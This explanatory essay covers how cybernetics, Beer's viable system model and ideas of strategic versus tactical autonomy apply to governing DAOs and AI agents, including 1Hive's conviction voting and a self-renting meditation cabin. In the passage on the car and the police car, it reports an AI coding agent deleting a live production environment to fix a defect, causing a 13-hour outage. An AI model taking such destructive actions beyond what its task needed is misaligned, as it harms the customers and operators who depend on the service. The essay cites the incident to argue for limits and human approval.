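# Michael Zargham and Kelsie Nabben on cybernetics as a precedent for governing autonomous systems

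## What did Zargham and Nabben take from cybernetics?

In 2022 Michael Zargham and Kelsie Nabben published *Aligning the Concept of "Decentralized Autonomous Organization" to Precedents in Cybernetics*. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group of people and software that coordinates through shared rules, which today usually run on a blockchain. Zargham and Nabben argued for a precedent in cybernetics, the study of how systems steer themselves using information about the results of their own actions. Cybernetics is older than Bitcoin, where most accounts of DAOs start. Zargham is a complex-systems engineer at BlockScience, a firm in Oakland, California. Nabben is an ethnographer, first at RMIT University in Australia and later at the European University Institute near Florence, who has studied blockchain communities by taking part in them. Their paper includes design principles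 from the study of complex adaptive systems and a case study of a DAO called 1Hive.

### DAOs and smart contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep together, so that no single owner can rewrite it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out its rules automatically. Suppose a DAO holds a treasury of digital tokens and a member proposes to pay a programmer from it. Other members vote with tokens that carry voting rights. A smart contract counts the votes and, if the proposal passes, releases the money without a treasurer's signature. Axelsen, Jensen and Ross (2022) write in *When is a DAO Decentralized?* that such a contract executes its logic "unconditionally and irreversibly" for as long as the blockchain is running.

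*Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (Hassan and De Filippi, 2021) defines a DAO as a blockchain-based system that lets people coordinate and govern themselves through self-executing rules, without central control. Scholars repeat this definition more often than any other. The first DAO to attract wide attention was TheDAO, a 2016 venture fund that drew 11,000 investors and about $150 million. An attacker soon drained a large sum from it. The code allowed this, and people had to decide how to respond. They disagreed, and the community split into two blockchains, Ethereum and Ethereum Classic.

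DAOs spread anyway, and by 2023 more than 12,000 of them held some $19 billion in their treasuries, according to figures collected by Axelsen, Jensen and Ross (2024) in *Do you need a DAO?* About 3 million of the DAOs' 9 million token holders were active voters. They also report a common complaint that many organisations called DAOs are neither decentralized nor autonomous. Some investors now criticize the early designs too. In *Can DAOs ride crypto's volatility and reinvent themselves?*, Weiss (2026) quotes Ali Yahya, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, on ten years spent "rediscovering the hard way that direct democracy is a bad idea."

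Nabben and Zargham's *The Ethnography of a 'Decentralized Autonomous Organization' (DAO)* (2022) describes a cultural bias towards governing by automation in blockchain circles, which encourages people to believe that code is autonomous once deployed. Nabben and Zargham found that, in practice, people are involved at many levels. They argue in chat channels, lobby in private messages and hold meetings that are never recorded on the ledger. A theory of DAOs that covers only the contracts leaves most of this out. Cybernetics covers both people and machines, and Zargham and Nabben drew on three parts of it.

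### Wiener's steersman

Asaro recounts in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the word "cybernetics" in the summer of 1947. Wiener took it from the Greek *kubernetes*, a steersman or ship's pilot. A steersman keeps checking for drift and correcting it, rather than computing the whole voyage in advance and then letting go of the tiller.

A household thermostat does the same in a cruder way. Someone sets the dial to 20 degrees. The thermostat compares that setting with its sensor's reading of 18 and switches the boiler on. As the room warms, the sensor keeps measuring the temperature, and the thermostat switches the boiler off when the reading reaches 20. Engineers call this a feedback loop because part of the system's output (heat) returns as an input (a temperature reading). This loop is negative, or balancing, because each correction shrinks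 the error. A positive, or reinforcing, loop enlarges a change, as when a microphone picks up its own sound from a nearby loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

The thermostat works without a model of the weather. Whenever the room falls below 20 degrees, whether because someone opened a window or for any other reason, the boiler comes on. But a person outside the loop chooses that target.

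Nabben, Wang and Zargham (2024), in *Decentralised Governance for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, cite the 2022 paper for the idea of governance as "steering". They describe the parts involved in engineering terms, as sensors that measure a system's state, actuators that change it, and loops that connect them. In this view, regulation and oversight are balancing loops because they let people notice and react to changes.

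Unlike a thermostat, the simple smart contract in the treasury example has no feedback. It takes in a vote total and puts out a payment, but doesn't measure whether the payment did any good. Some blockchain software does use feedback as a thermostat does. Every 2,016 blocks, Bitcoin's software compares the time those blocks took with a two-week target and makes mining harder or easier accordingly. But most of what people need to know to run a DAO is harder to measure than the time between blocks, and Nabben and colleagues observe that blockchain networks lack monitoring because they have no central authority to do it. Feedback then works badly and the system becomes hard to steer. The attention to feedback, which DAO designers can easily forget to build in, is probably the most practical thing Zargham and Nabben took from Wiener's tradition.

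The steersman is an awkward precedent for people who want to organise without a ruler. In *Anarchist Cybernetics*, the political theorist Thomas Swann points out that Plato compared rule by an enlightened philosopher king to a pilot steering a ship. But Swann also quotes the British anarchist Colin Ward, who in 1966 saw something close to anarchism in cybernetics, "with its emphasis on self-organising systems". A feedback loop is compatible with either kind of politics, because it needs a goal and a correction, which one person or many people can supply.

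### Beer's viable system

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, applied cybernetics to firms and governments. In *The Cybernetic Brain*, Andrew Pickering places Beer in the second generation of British cyberneticians, who, like the first, were interested in the brain as an organ of adaptation. Beer called cybernetics "the science of effective organization", a phrase that Nabben and colleagues adopt. An organisation is effective if it is viable, meaning that it can go on pursuing its purpose while keeping a stable relation to its changing surroundings.

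Beer's viable system model names five functions that any such organisation has to perform. The right-hand column below illustrates each with a possible counterpart in a DAO.

| Function | What it does | Possible counterpart in a DAO |
|---|---|---|
| System 1: operations | Does the work the organisation exists for | Working groups that write software or award grants |
| System 2: coordination | Keeps the working units from getting in each other's way | Shared schedules, standards and chat channels |
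| System 3: control | Divides resources among the units and checks how they use them | Budgets, audits and payments from the treasury |
| System 4: intelligence | Watches the outside world and plans for change | Members who follow attacks, new laws and rival projects |
| System 5: policy | Settles purpose and identity, and weighs present needs against future ones | A constitution and the votes that amend it |

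The functions are jobs, and one person or committee may do several of them. The model is also recursive: each unit in System 1 should itself be a viable system with its own five functions, and the whole organisation is a unit in something larger. A grants team therefore runs its own affairs, and the wider DAO limits it only as much as is needed to hold the teams together. Beer held that a viable organism is both centralized and decentralized, "both things at once, in different dimensions," in words that Nabben and colleagues quote. This corrects the DAO movement's emphasis on decentralization, because it means members should ask which functions to share out and which to keep together, rather than how decentralized their DAO is.

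The table also suggests that smart contracts help least with System 4. They are good at the routine parts of Systems 1 to 3, such as paying, counting and enforcing budgets, but a program fixed in advance is poorly suited to spotting things its writers did not foresee. Axelsen and colleagues raise a similar concern for different reasons in their 2024 article, warning that smart contracts and decentralized consensus may be too cumbersome for an organisation that has to adapt fast to outside shocks.

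Beer had a chance to try these ideas on a national economy. Lujan (2026), in *Story of the Network*, recalls Project Cybersyn, which Beer worked on in Chile from 1971 under President Salvador Allende. The project was meant to give factory managers local control while linking their factories through a network. The military coup of 1973 ended it before it could show whether the model works at that scale.

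### The observer in the loop

Someone has to choose the temperature on a thermostat, and someone decided that the device should measure temperature and ignore damp, noise and the heating bill. Second-order cybernetics also studies the observer who makes these choices and so describes and steers the system. In a 1967 address to the American Society for Cybernetics, the anthropologist Margaret Mead asked why the society did not apply its methods to itself. The physicist Heinz von Foerster later defined first-order cybernetics as the cybernetics of observed systems and second-order cybernetics as the cybernetics of observing systems.

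In Nabben and colleagues' account of second-order cybernetics, the observer stands outside the system, and an overarching feedback loop connects the two. Von Foerster held nearly the opposite view, that the person who describes and steers a system is already part of it. Their paper gives the observer's role to shared records and rules on a blockchain, which supervise the individual controllers. A controller placed over other controllers still looks like first-order cybernetics, unless the account also covers the people who decide what it measures.

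Nabben and Zargham's *The Ethnography of a 'Decentralized Autonomous Organization' (DAO)* stays closer to Mead. In it, an ethnographer joins a DAO, watches how its members actually make decisions and reports back to them, and they can then change what they do. The study is therefore one of the organisation's own feedback loops, and the ethnographer cannot observe it from a neutral position.

### Two histories of one name

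The historical part of the argument rests on a paper that Werner Dilger, a German computer scientist, presented in 1997 at an IEEE conference on systems, man and cybernetics. Its title described a "Decentralized Autonomous Organization of the Intelligent Home" modelled on the immune system. An immune system has no commanding organ. Its cells respond locally, signal to one another and together distinguish the body's own tissue from intruders. Nabben (2022) writes in *DAO Design Patterns* that Dilger planned a house along the same lines, in which agents exchange and interpret messages until the whole system fulfils its task, and the system identifies, defines and maintains a "self". Nabben tells this story under the heading "Rule of First Mention".

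The blockchain name has its own documented history. Wright (2021), in *The rise of decentralized autonomous organizations*, credits the software developer Dan Larimer with first proposing the idea in an article on Bitcoin's security costs, published on 7 September 2013. Larimer described Bitcoin as a company whose shareholders were the people who held the currency. Vitalik Buterin, later a co-founder of Ethereum, took up the "decentralized autonomous corporation" in *Bitcoin Magazine* the same month. Hassan and De Filippi report that early advocates promised these corporations would pay dividends, resist corruption and run "without any human involvement". The word "corporation" soon proved too narrow for projects with no shareholders to pay, and by 2014 Buterin was writing about "organizations" instead.

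Buterin has claimed to have coined the term. The bibliography of Nabben (2023), in *Governance by Algorithms*, lists a 2016 post of his whose web address includes the words "I invented the term in 2013". Dilger had used it sixteen years earlier, so Buterin was not the first, though he may well have come up with it independently.

### Descent or resemblance

Dilger's first use doesn't prove that he influenced Larimer or Buterin, because there is no sign that either of them read him or read someone who had. Nabben and Zargham come close to saying this in their ethnography. They describe Dilger's idea as "in the ether" of blockchain communities, which developed their own version "without acknowledgment of prior mention".

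There are also reasons to think that the blockchain phrase arose separately. It was formed by changing one word of an earlier phrase, for a reason that people at the time understood. "Organization" also seems to have a different meaning in Dilger's title, where a decentralized autonomous organization *of the intelligent home* is a way of organising a house, whereas Buterin's organization is a body with members and funds. Hassan and De Filippi, who noted Dilger's paper a year before Zargham and Nabben did, mention another use from the 1990s, for nonviolent direct action in the movement against corporate globalisation. Early use of the words isn't enough to show that DAOs descend from cybernetics, since the same reasoning would support descent from that movement almost as well.

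An indirect influence is more plausible. Dubberly and Pangaro (2015), in *How cybernetics connects computing, counterculture, and design*, trace personal ties and published influences from Wiener and Beer's circles to early computing and the American counterculture. Lujan extends this history to the "cypherpunks", privacy activists of the 1990s who hoped to protect freedom with encryption, and then to DAOs. But Lujan mostly lists books and movements in chronological order and notes what they have in common, and does not identify a cypherpunk who took a design from Beer. The essay also appears on the website of a movement that promotes blockchain communities and benefits from a distinguished pedigree.

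Nabben and Zargham do not give DAOs a single origin. Nabben (2022), in *The socio-political history of DAO*, traces them to the cypherpunks and to military research on networks that could survive an attack, and does not mention cybernetics. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023), which both co-wrote with many others, dates the idea to blockchain discussions around 2013. These histories would be hard to reconcile with a claim that DAOs descend from cybernetics, but they are consistent with the milder claim in the title of their joint 2022 paper, where they "align" a concept to "precedents". A lawyer can cite a precedent that the parties to a case had never heard of, as long as the earlier case is alike in the respects that matter.

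The argument therefore depends on resemblance, and Dilger's paper isn't essential to it. Without that paper, a DAO would still be a system of people and machines that has to find out what its own actions have done. But DAOs resemble other things too. In *A Prehistory of DAOs*, Kei Kreutler finds a precedent in the Rochdale Principles, the rules that a society of weavers drew up for their cooperative in 1844, and argues that a DAO could easily have written them today. That comparison is at least as close, and it draws attention to the fact that members can sell their votes, because the tokens that carry voting rights trade on a market. A diagram of feedback loops can miss this. To be worth using alongside the cooperative precedent, cybernetics has to help people build or repair a DAO. Others had already tried it for that purpose. In August 2021 a writer using the name lemp, in *DAOs and The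 Cybernetic Organization*, offered principles for designing DAOs based on the work of W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and early cybernetician.

Academic readers have made little use of the history in the paper. Axelsen and colleagues cite it in passing in a 2022 article, in a list of fields that use the word "decentralization". In a 2024 article, they cite it for the idea that software formalises, automates and enforces a DAO's rules, which is roughly the view that Zargham and Nabben set out to widen. But in *Aligning DAOs and Cybernetics* (2022), a podcast interview with Nabben, the host of The Blockchain Socialist called the paper one of the most interesting pieces on DAOs they had read.

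Beer's followers took an interest as well. On 31 January 2024 Zargham gave a webinar for Metaphorum, a group that develops Beer's work. The announcement, *From Viable Organizations to Viable Ecologies* (Metaphorum, 2024), advertised an account of a DAO community "designed and run as a viable system". The session was also meant to start a special interest group on DAOs and Beer's model. This DAO descends from cybernetics, because people who knew Beer's model built it on that model. That doesn't show where Larimer and Buterin got their idea, but it lets the DAO's members see whether the model helps in practice.

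## What does it mean for an organisation or a machine to be autonomous?

"Autonomous" is the most confusing word in "decentralized autonomous organization" because it can mean two things. A self-governing province is autonomous because it makes its own laws. A robot vacuum cleaner is also called autonomous if it finds its own way around the furniture, even though its owner decided that the floor should be clean.

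Philosophers usually begin with the autonomy of people, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes as the capacity to live by reasons and motives of one's own, free of manipulation and other distorting forces. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it keeps working without a person directing each step. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, call confusing the two a category mistake, like asking whether one number is heavier than another. They think the mistake does harm because a company can blame an accident on a system's "autonomous behavior" and draw attention away from the people who trained the system and set its permissions.

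DAOs inherited both meanings of autonomy. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) describes a dispute over whether a DAO should be fully automated, or whether transparent and clear decision-making is enough to make it autonomous. An organisation can have one kind of autonomy without the other. If a DAO's contracts pay every grant automatically but three large token holders decide every vote, the DAO is highly automated but most of its members have no part in governing it. A village cooperative that keeps its accounts in a paper ledger may have little automation but be governed by all its members.

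It helps to specify whom an agent is autonomous from, and about what. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots interact, do this with three terms. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) cites a definition in which agent X is autonomous from agent Y about goal B. The cooperative might be autonomous from the national government about what it pays its members, but not about tax.

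### Swann's two kinds of autonomy

In his slides *Effective Freedom and Collective Autonomy* (14 April 2022), Zargham worked through *Control (Part II)*, a 2021 chapter from Thomas Swann's book on anarchism and cybernetics. Swann distinguishes functional autonomy, which comes from cybernetics, from collective autonomy, which comes from anarchism and related social movements.

Functional autonomy is the extent to which a part of a system can respond to events as it sees fit. Swann's 2015 doctoral thesis, also called *Anarchist Cybernetics*, explains it with a café. If the rules allow only hummus and roast vegetable sandwiches, the staff have no autonomy and the café can't satisfy customers who want something else. If the staff may offer anything, including massages and bicycle repairs, the business is no longer recognisable as a café. A workable café lets the staff choose among fillings. This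 is a claim about what keeps an organisation going, and Stafford Beer kept it separate from ethical and political arguments for freedom. Beer thought the right amount of autonomy could be computed, while Swann expects members to negotiate it.

Political autonomy is a person's or group's freedom from control by others. In the liberal view that Swann describes, individuals are autonomous when they are free of external constraint. Few of the Dutch activists Swann interviewed wanted this kind of autonomy. One, who had taken part in Occupy Amsterdam, complained of people there who insisted "we're individuals and we'll do our own thing". Swann uses "collective autonomy" to mean people's scope to decide and act within limits they have set together. Zargham points out that individual and collective autonomy are in tension because nobody lives completely independently of other people.

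### Zargham's addition

Swann had defined functional autonomy as tactical, meaning the power to choose how to pursue a goal. Zargham noticed that this left a gap in the chapter, because tactics make sense only once someone has set the goal, so he added strategic autonomy, the power to set goals. A café worker who picks a filling has tactical autonomy, while whoever decided to run the café had strategic autonomy.

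Zargham's addition is smaller than it looks, since Swann had already written at length about strategy. But Swann treated strategy mainly as an agreed framework that limits tactics, while Zargham made it something that a particular person, group or machine can have or lack. Tally's *A Look into Autonomy and How DAOs Use Working Groups*, whose writer was preparing a BlockScience article on Swann's chapter, gives a good example. The founders of Wildfire DAO told its working groups neither what to work on nor how to do it, so the groups had both kinds of functional autonomy within the DAO's overall mission.

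Zargham returned to the subject in a 2023 essay with Zartler, Nabben, Goldberg and Emmett, *Disambiguating Autonomy: Ceding Control in favor of Coordination*. Nabben and colleagues cite that essay and Swann's book for the distinction between strategic and tactical autonomy, but they describe strategic autonomy as "how decisions are made", which isn't quite the same as the power to set goals. A DAO's members might control every detail of their voting system while a founder's charter fixes the DAO's purpose, so Zargham's 2022 wording is better for identifying who is in charge.

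### The car and the police car

Zargham wouldn't get an autonomous car that didn't let him decide where it was going. A passenger wants strategic autonomy over the destination and is happy to leave the car tactical autonomy over lanes, speed and braking. The car has no political autonomy, which no one would consider oppression, but the passenger keeps their individual political autonomy because nobody else decides where they go.

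If the autonomous car belongs to the police and the passenger is under arrest, the car still has tactical autonomy over the driving, but the police now have strategic autonomy because they choose the destination. The passenger has neither kind of functional autonomy and has also lost the political autonomy to go elsewhere. Zargham describes this as collective autonomy overriding individual autonomy, through what is "hopefully" a legitimate government.

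The two cars could be the same model running the same software, in which case an engineer who tested only the car could not tell whether it was being used for a taxi ride or an arrest.

In this example, the destination is easy to separate from the route, but the line between ends and means is often less clear. A passenger who asks for the scenic road has made the route part of the goal. Tactical autonomy can also do a lot of damage on its own. Medsker and Virmani describe an incident in December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a cloud service. The agent deleted the production environment (the live version that customers use) in order to rebuild it, and the outage lasted 13 hours. Kiro was still pursuing the goal it had been given, but it chose a terrible way to do so. People who keep strategic autonomy for themselves therefore still have to limit the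 means a machine may use.

### Three limits

Zargham lists three constraints on the autonomous parts of an organisation, which Swann took from Beer. A DAO's grants team can illustrate them.

1. The part must coordinate with the other parts. The grants team can't promise money that the software team has already spent. Swann notes that this falls short of cooperation, since the two teams need only stay out of each other's way.
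2. The part must act within the intentions of the whole organisation. If the DAO exists to fund open-source software, the team can choose which projects to fund but can't buy racehorses.
3. The part must face the possibility of exclusion. If the team threatens the survival of the DAO, the other members can remove it.

Beer condensed these into the rule that a part can do what it likes as long as "it continues to belong". Swann admits that exclusion is the constraint anarchists find hardest to accept.

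A peer-to-peer network can exclude a participant without anyone deciding to do so. Zargham observes that a protocol's rules are so clear that a participant who breaks them has in effect left. If a computer applies different rules to a blockchain, its copy of the ledger no longer matches the others. Zargham compares this to etiquette, though a dinner guest who offends can apologise, and a protocol allows nothing similar unless its designers build it in.

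Blockchain developers' use of "consensus" can also mislead, because agreement among computers doesn't show that people agree. Consensus protocols let computers agree on the state of a ledger, which in Zargham's scheme gives the machines tactical autonomy. People exercise strategic autonomy when they reach consensus on goals and rules that everyone can support or at least live with.

### Who has to agree?

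Constraints like these can be useful but unjust. Zargham quotes Beer's answer that "people must endorse the regulatory model at the heart of the viable system" they belong to. Zargham's condition is stricter. People may see rules constraining them as legitimate when the rules help the group pursue its goals, but only if those people had strategic autonomy over the goals.

Someone who joins a DAO three years after its founders wrote its constitution may, by Beer's test, have endorsed the rules just by joining. By Zargham's test, read literally, the rules aren't legitimate for this newcomer, who had no part in setting the goals. Beer's test seems too easy to pass, since people will endorse almost anything they are used to. Zargham's would require every organisation to set its goals again with each new member. A sensible compromise is to keep the goals open to amendment by a procedure that newcomers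 can really use. DAOs that give votes in proportion to tokens would find this standard hard to meet, because newcomers with little money have little say in them.

A foreign tourist in the police car is a harder case, since the tourist never gets to vote on the country's laws. If the tourist has just assaulted someone, most people would still consider the arrest legitimate, because the law protects the victim as well as binding the attacker. Zargham's condition works for the rules of a club or a cooperative, whose members mostly constrain themselves, but it can't fully account for legitimacy when rules also protect other people.

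The right to leave an organisation protects members less when their alternatives are worse. Ferreira and Li (2024), in *Governance and Management of Autonomous Organizations*, model an organisation that can't rely on outsiders to enforce its contracts. Its managers can punish subordinates, but the subordinates' right to exit limits this power. Suppose a programmer earns $3,000 a month from a DAO and could earn $2,500 elsewhere. The managers can fine the programmer up to $500 a month before leaving becomes the better choice. If the programmer could earn only $500 elsewhere, the managers can take up to $2,500 a month.

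Zargham's condition doesn't cover members' ability to leave. That is partly a strength, because a member who helped set the goals can regard the rules as their own even if leaving would be ruinous. But a member who depends on the DAO for a living may vote as its managers wish for fear of expulsion, and then their say in the goals is only nominal. Beer's third constraint affects these people most. Anyone checking whether a DAO meets the legitimacy condition should therefore consider what members would lose by leaving, as well as whether they had a vote.

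### Autonomy as an ideal

In *What Tech Futurists Get Wrong About Human Autonomy*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, the political economist Divya Siddarth and Nabben ask whether technologists should want so much autonomy. They contrast two ideals. Enthusiasts for artificial general intelligence hope for freedom from need, with machines that govern themselves and do the work while people enjoy the results. Blockchain enthusiasts hope for freedom from control by banks, companies and governments, and try to secure it by automating the rules.

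Siddarth and Nabben think that both ideals undermine their own aims. The AI ideal concentrates data, computers and capital, and leaves people little say in how they live. The blockchain ideal promises everyone a say, but the price of tokens or computing power keeps most people out of governance. Both groups hope to remove human fallibility, but this also removes the disagreement and deliberation that people need to work out what they want. Siddarth and Nabben prefer interdependence, with AI that helps people coordinate and blockchains that support worker cooperatives and allocate votes by person instead of by token.

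In Zargham's terms, people who follow the AI ideal give machines strategic autonomy in exchange for comfort, and people who follow the blockchain ideal mistake the functional autonomy of code for the political autonomy of its users. This is a fair criticism of the grander promises. But Siddarth and Nabben go too far when they call it a mistake to believe that automation can achieve "any meaningful autonomy at all". Zargham's passenger is a counterexample. Someone who can't drive because of poor eyesight gains a good deal of independence from a self-driving car, as long as they choose where it goes.

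### Five roles for a user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in 2025, offers a more recent scheme for machines. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to act without its user's involvement, and names five levels after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What control the user keeps |
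|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks | Can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, and asks for advice | Can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it hits a blocker or needs a sign-off | Approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Works entirely alone | Can read logs and use an emergency off-switch |

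The essay follows one agent, with the same model and tools, through all five levels as it helps with a research report. At level 1 it suggests search terms, and at level 5 it delivers the finished report. Developers can therefore choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. But *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a test that makes the measured level depend partly on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then increases user involvement until the agent succeeds, and sets the level by how much help it needed. An incompetent agent built to run alone would need a lot of help and so score low for autonomy.

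The user makes the original request at every level, so the five levels mostly divide up what Zargham calls tactical autonomy. They are much finer than Zargham's scheme, which has no place for pausing a machine or requiring its user's approval. In Kiro's case, a level 4 agent that asked before any consequential action would have given an engineer the chance to stop the deletion, provided that the agent recognised deletion as consequential and the engineer read the request before approving it. The essay lists both conditions as open problems.

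The levels leave out everyone except the user. In the police car, the user is the officer who enters the destination, and the person under arrest has no role in the scheme. The essay also proposes that an outside body issue certificates capping the level at which an agent may operate. A taxi and a police car with the same equipment on the same streets could hold identical certificates. Asking Zargham's questions about who set the goal, and whether the people it affects had a say, would reveal the difference.

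The user can also be another program. In one of the essay's examples, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot sends a request to a specialist medical agent, becoming that agent's user. The request is only the chatbot's means of answering the person, but it becomes the medical agent's goal. Strategic and tactical autonomy are relative, according to Zargham's slides, and one system's tactics can set another's strategy. Reserving goals for people is simple enough with one passenger and one car, but in a long chain of agents, people also have to check the goals that the programs set for one another.

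## How do people steer a system that runs itself?

A thermostat runs by itself, but anyone in the room can change its setting. A DAO has many settings, and its members may not know where to find them all. Nabben and colleagues use the term "governance surface" for all the parameters through which people can change a system's rules or boundaries. *Open Problems in DAOs* compares it to a control surface, such as the flaps a pilot moves to turn an aeroplane.

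For a DAO that runs a lending service, the governance surface might include the interest rate, the fee on each loan and the share of votes needed to change either. Members can change these by voting on a proposal, much as they approve a payment, as Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) describe in *Slaying the Dragon*. But many DAOs vote on cheaper platforms outside the blockchain, and then nothing changes until someone who holds the keys carries out the decision. Keyholders can ignore the vote, so their keys are also part of the governance surface.

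Engineers want a system to be observable and controllable. It is observable if they can infer its state from its outputs, and controllable if they can move it to a different state with an input. A DAO's treasury is both, because anyone can read the balance on the ledger and members can vote to spend it. The quality of the work it pays for is harder to observe, because the ledger records only the payment. Members' enthusiasm is hard to control because no parameter sets it.

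A system like this has two loops. The inner loop runs it under the existing rules, for example by charging the same fee on every loan. In the outer loop, people look at the results and change the rules, for example by cutting the fee when borrowers start to leave.

### 1Hive's covenant and court

1Hive, the DAO in Zargham and Nabben's 2022 case study, issues a currency called Honey and distributes it to projects that its members propose. Members with more Honey have more influence. Since rich outsiders can buy Honey, 1Hive believes it needs rules and a dispute process that hold even against people with much more capital.

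The rules are in 1Hive's *Community Covenant*, a plain-English document about values and customs that a program couldn't check. Under the covenant, a member who submits a proposal locks up Honey as a deposit to attest that the proposal complies. Another member can dispute this through a system called Celeste. According to Gardens, 1Hive's project to package its methods for other communities, Celeste drafts a random group of "keepers", each verified as a distinct person. If the keepers find the proposal compatible with the covenant, it goes ahead. Otherwise, Celeste blocks it.

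1Hive's *Key Concepts* asks keepers to vote for what they expect the plurality of keepers to decide, rather than what they personally think is right, and the system penalises those who guess wrong. The hope is that people trying to match one another will settle on the most widely acceptable reading of the covenant. This should work when the covenant is clear. When it isn't, a keeper who thinks a proposal breaks the covenant but expects the others to allow it does best by allowing it too.

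Celeste can stop a proposal but can't rewrite the rules. 1Hive needs its outer loop for that, and 1Hive's *Dispute #7* records a case of the loop working. After the dispute, members changed the covenant to make it more useful to keepers. They also changed the voting parameters, after discussions that focused on raising the spending limit to let more Honey flow. They decided against listing specific prohibitions and kept a covenant based on values, which leaves more to the keepers' judgement.

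### How conviction builds

1Hive's everyday spending goes through conviction voting, for which Zargham designed the original algorithm. Members put tokens behind a proposal and can move them at any time, and their support builds for as long as the tokens stay. There are no votes against. The rule is:

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + x

Here y is the proposal's conviction, x is the number of tokens currently behind it, and a is the fraction of the old conviction that survives each time step. Suppose a is 0.9 and supporters stake 100 tokens on a new proposal. Conviction is 100 after one step, 0.9 × 100 + 100 = 190 after two, and 271 after three. Each step adds 100 but removes a tenth of a growing total, so the increases shrink. At 1,000, the loss would equal the 100 added, so conviction approaches 1,000 without passing it. In general the ceiling is x/(1 − a), which *EthParis conviction math* derives along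 with the time needed to get halfway there.

If a is 0.95, the ceiling is 2,000. That seems to make the supporters twice as powerful, but it doesn't, because the pass mark doubles too. *The Trigger Function*, a technical notebook on 1Hive's version, gives the conviction a proposal needs as:

ρS / ((1 − a)(β − r)²)

S is the number of tokens taking part in governance, r is the share of the common pool that the proposal requests, β is a cap on that share, and ρ is a scale factor. The term 1 − a appears in both the pass mark and the ceiling, so it cancels out of any comparison between them. The table uses the notebook's sample values of 0.2 for β and 0.0025 for ρ. It assumes that 200 tokens take part and 100 of them back a request for 10% of the pool.

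| | a = 0.9 | a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction after steps 1, 2 and 3 | 100, 190, 271 | 100, 195, 285 |
| Ceiling | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Steps to reach half the ceiling | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| Conviction needed to pass | 500 | 1,000 |
| First step at which the proposal passes | 7 | 14 |

If each step is a day, the same supporters get their money in one week or two, depending on a. Choosing a is therefore an act of governance. A low value lets members respond quickly to an emergency, but it also helps someone who buys tokens on Monday to raid the pool by the following Monday. A high value gives other members longer to notice and open a dispute, but support also lingers after supporters withdraw their tokens, because conviction decays as slowly as it grew. The right value depends on whether members worry more about haste or delay, so mathematics can't determine it.

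In real software, this choice can be hard to recognise. *Sunday Funday Forum Session*, a set of working notes by a community that planned to reuse 1Hive's code, lists 0.9999599 per block as the default value of a, for a half-life of three days. That half-life is correct if a new block arrives every 15 seconds, but on a blockchain with a block every five seconds it would be one day. A member who voted for 0.9999599 without knowing the block time wouldn't know which half-life they had chosen.

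The spending cap can also mislead. *Open Problems in DAOs* suggests borrowing reachability analysis from robotics, which works out the states a system could reach through any sequence of actions. With the notebook's sample values, the cap is 20% of the pool, but even permanent, unanimous support is only enough for a request of 15%. But the cap applies to each proposal separately, so the supporters in the table could take 10% of the pool, then 10% of the remainder a week later, and so on. After ten rounds, only 35% of the pool would be left, unless new money came in. The other members can't vote against these proposals, so they would have to challenge them under the covenant or change the parameters.

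Conviction voting does little to offset inequality of wealth. *EthParis conviction math* shows that conviction adds up, so 100 tokens have the same effect whether one person or a hundred people stake them. Nobody gains by splitting their tokens among fake identities, but a rich member still outweighs many poor ones. 1Hive relies on the covenant and Celeste to deal with that.

### A cabin with its own wallet

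Nabben and colleagues chose a case from architecture, a small wooden meditation cabin called No1s1 (short for "no-one's-one"), which a researcher at ETH Zurich designed and built with collaborators. The cabin is a cyber-physical system, meaning that computers sense and act on the physical world through feedback loops. Smart contracts manage payments and store the access rules. A Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, controls the cabin's cryptocurrency wallet, so no landlord has to approve each visit. The team tested the cabin at several live events, including one at ETH's pavilion at the World Economic Forum.

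One loop manages energy. A solar panel charges a battery, which powers everything else. The cabin sends the battery's charge level to the blockchain, and that level determines how long a visitor may rent the space. At 80% charge, a visitor can book more than two hours. Each visit uses electricity, so a long stay in bad weather leaves less time for the next visitor. This balancing loop keeps people from booking time that the battery can't support.

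The other loop controls access. The visitor chooses a duration and pays a deposit, which in many tests was one unit of "test ETH", practice money for trying out Ethereum software. The visitor then receives a QR code calculated from their username, location and wallet address, and shows it to a camera on the cabin. The cabin looks up the payment on the blockchain and unlocks the door. The system uses an ultrasonic distance sensor and the state of the lock to work out whether the cabin is occupied. If it is, the door stays locked to everyone else.

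These sensors make charge, payment and occupancy observable, but none measures whether a visitor managed to meditate, which is the cabin's purpose. People would have to find that out in the outer loop, perhaps by asking visitors, and then adjust parameters such as the price.

The paper considers giving governance rights to the investors who paid for the cabin, to its users, or to the workers who monitor and maintain it. Investors would probably want a higher price than users would, and maintenance workers might care more about having time between visits. Nabben and colleagues expect a mixture to be best, with different rights to vote, propose changes or veto them. They also point out that a house can last for hundreds of years, so the people with a stake in its construction won't be those with a stake in its demolition.

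The team built and tested No1s1's automation but left open who should govern it. The project is good evidence that a building can take a deposit and open its own door, but not yet that a group of people can govern such a building well.

A later prototype did include a working outer loop. *Autonomous Building Cyber-Physical Systems Using Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2024) describes a test in which a DAO member proposed a minimum temperature of 17°C for a smart building. Members voted and executed the decision, and the new threshold appeared in the smart contract. *Open Problems in DAOs* distinguishes verification, which establishes that a system meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that it serves its purpose in the real world. The temperature test verified that a vote could change the threshold, but validation would also require finding out whether 17°C is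 comfortable and whether the people exposed to that temperature had a vote.

### Where the observer stands

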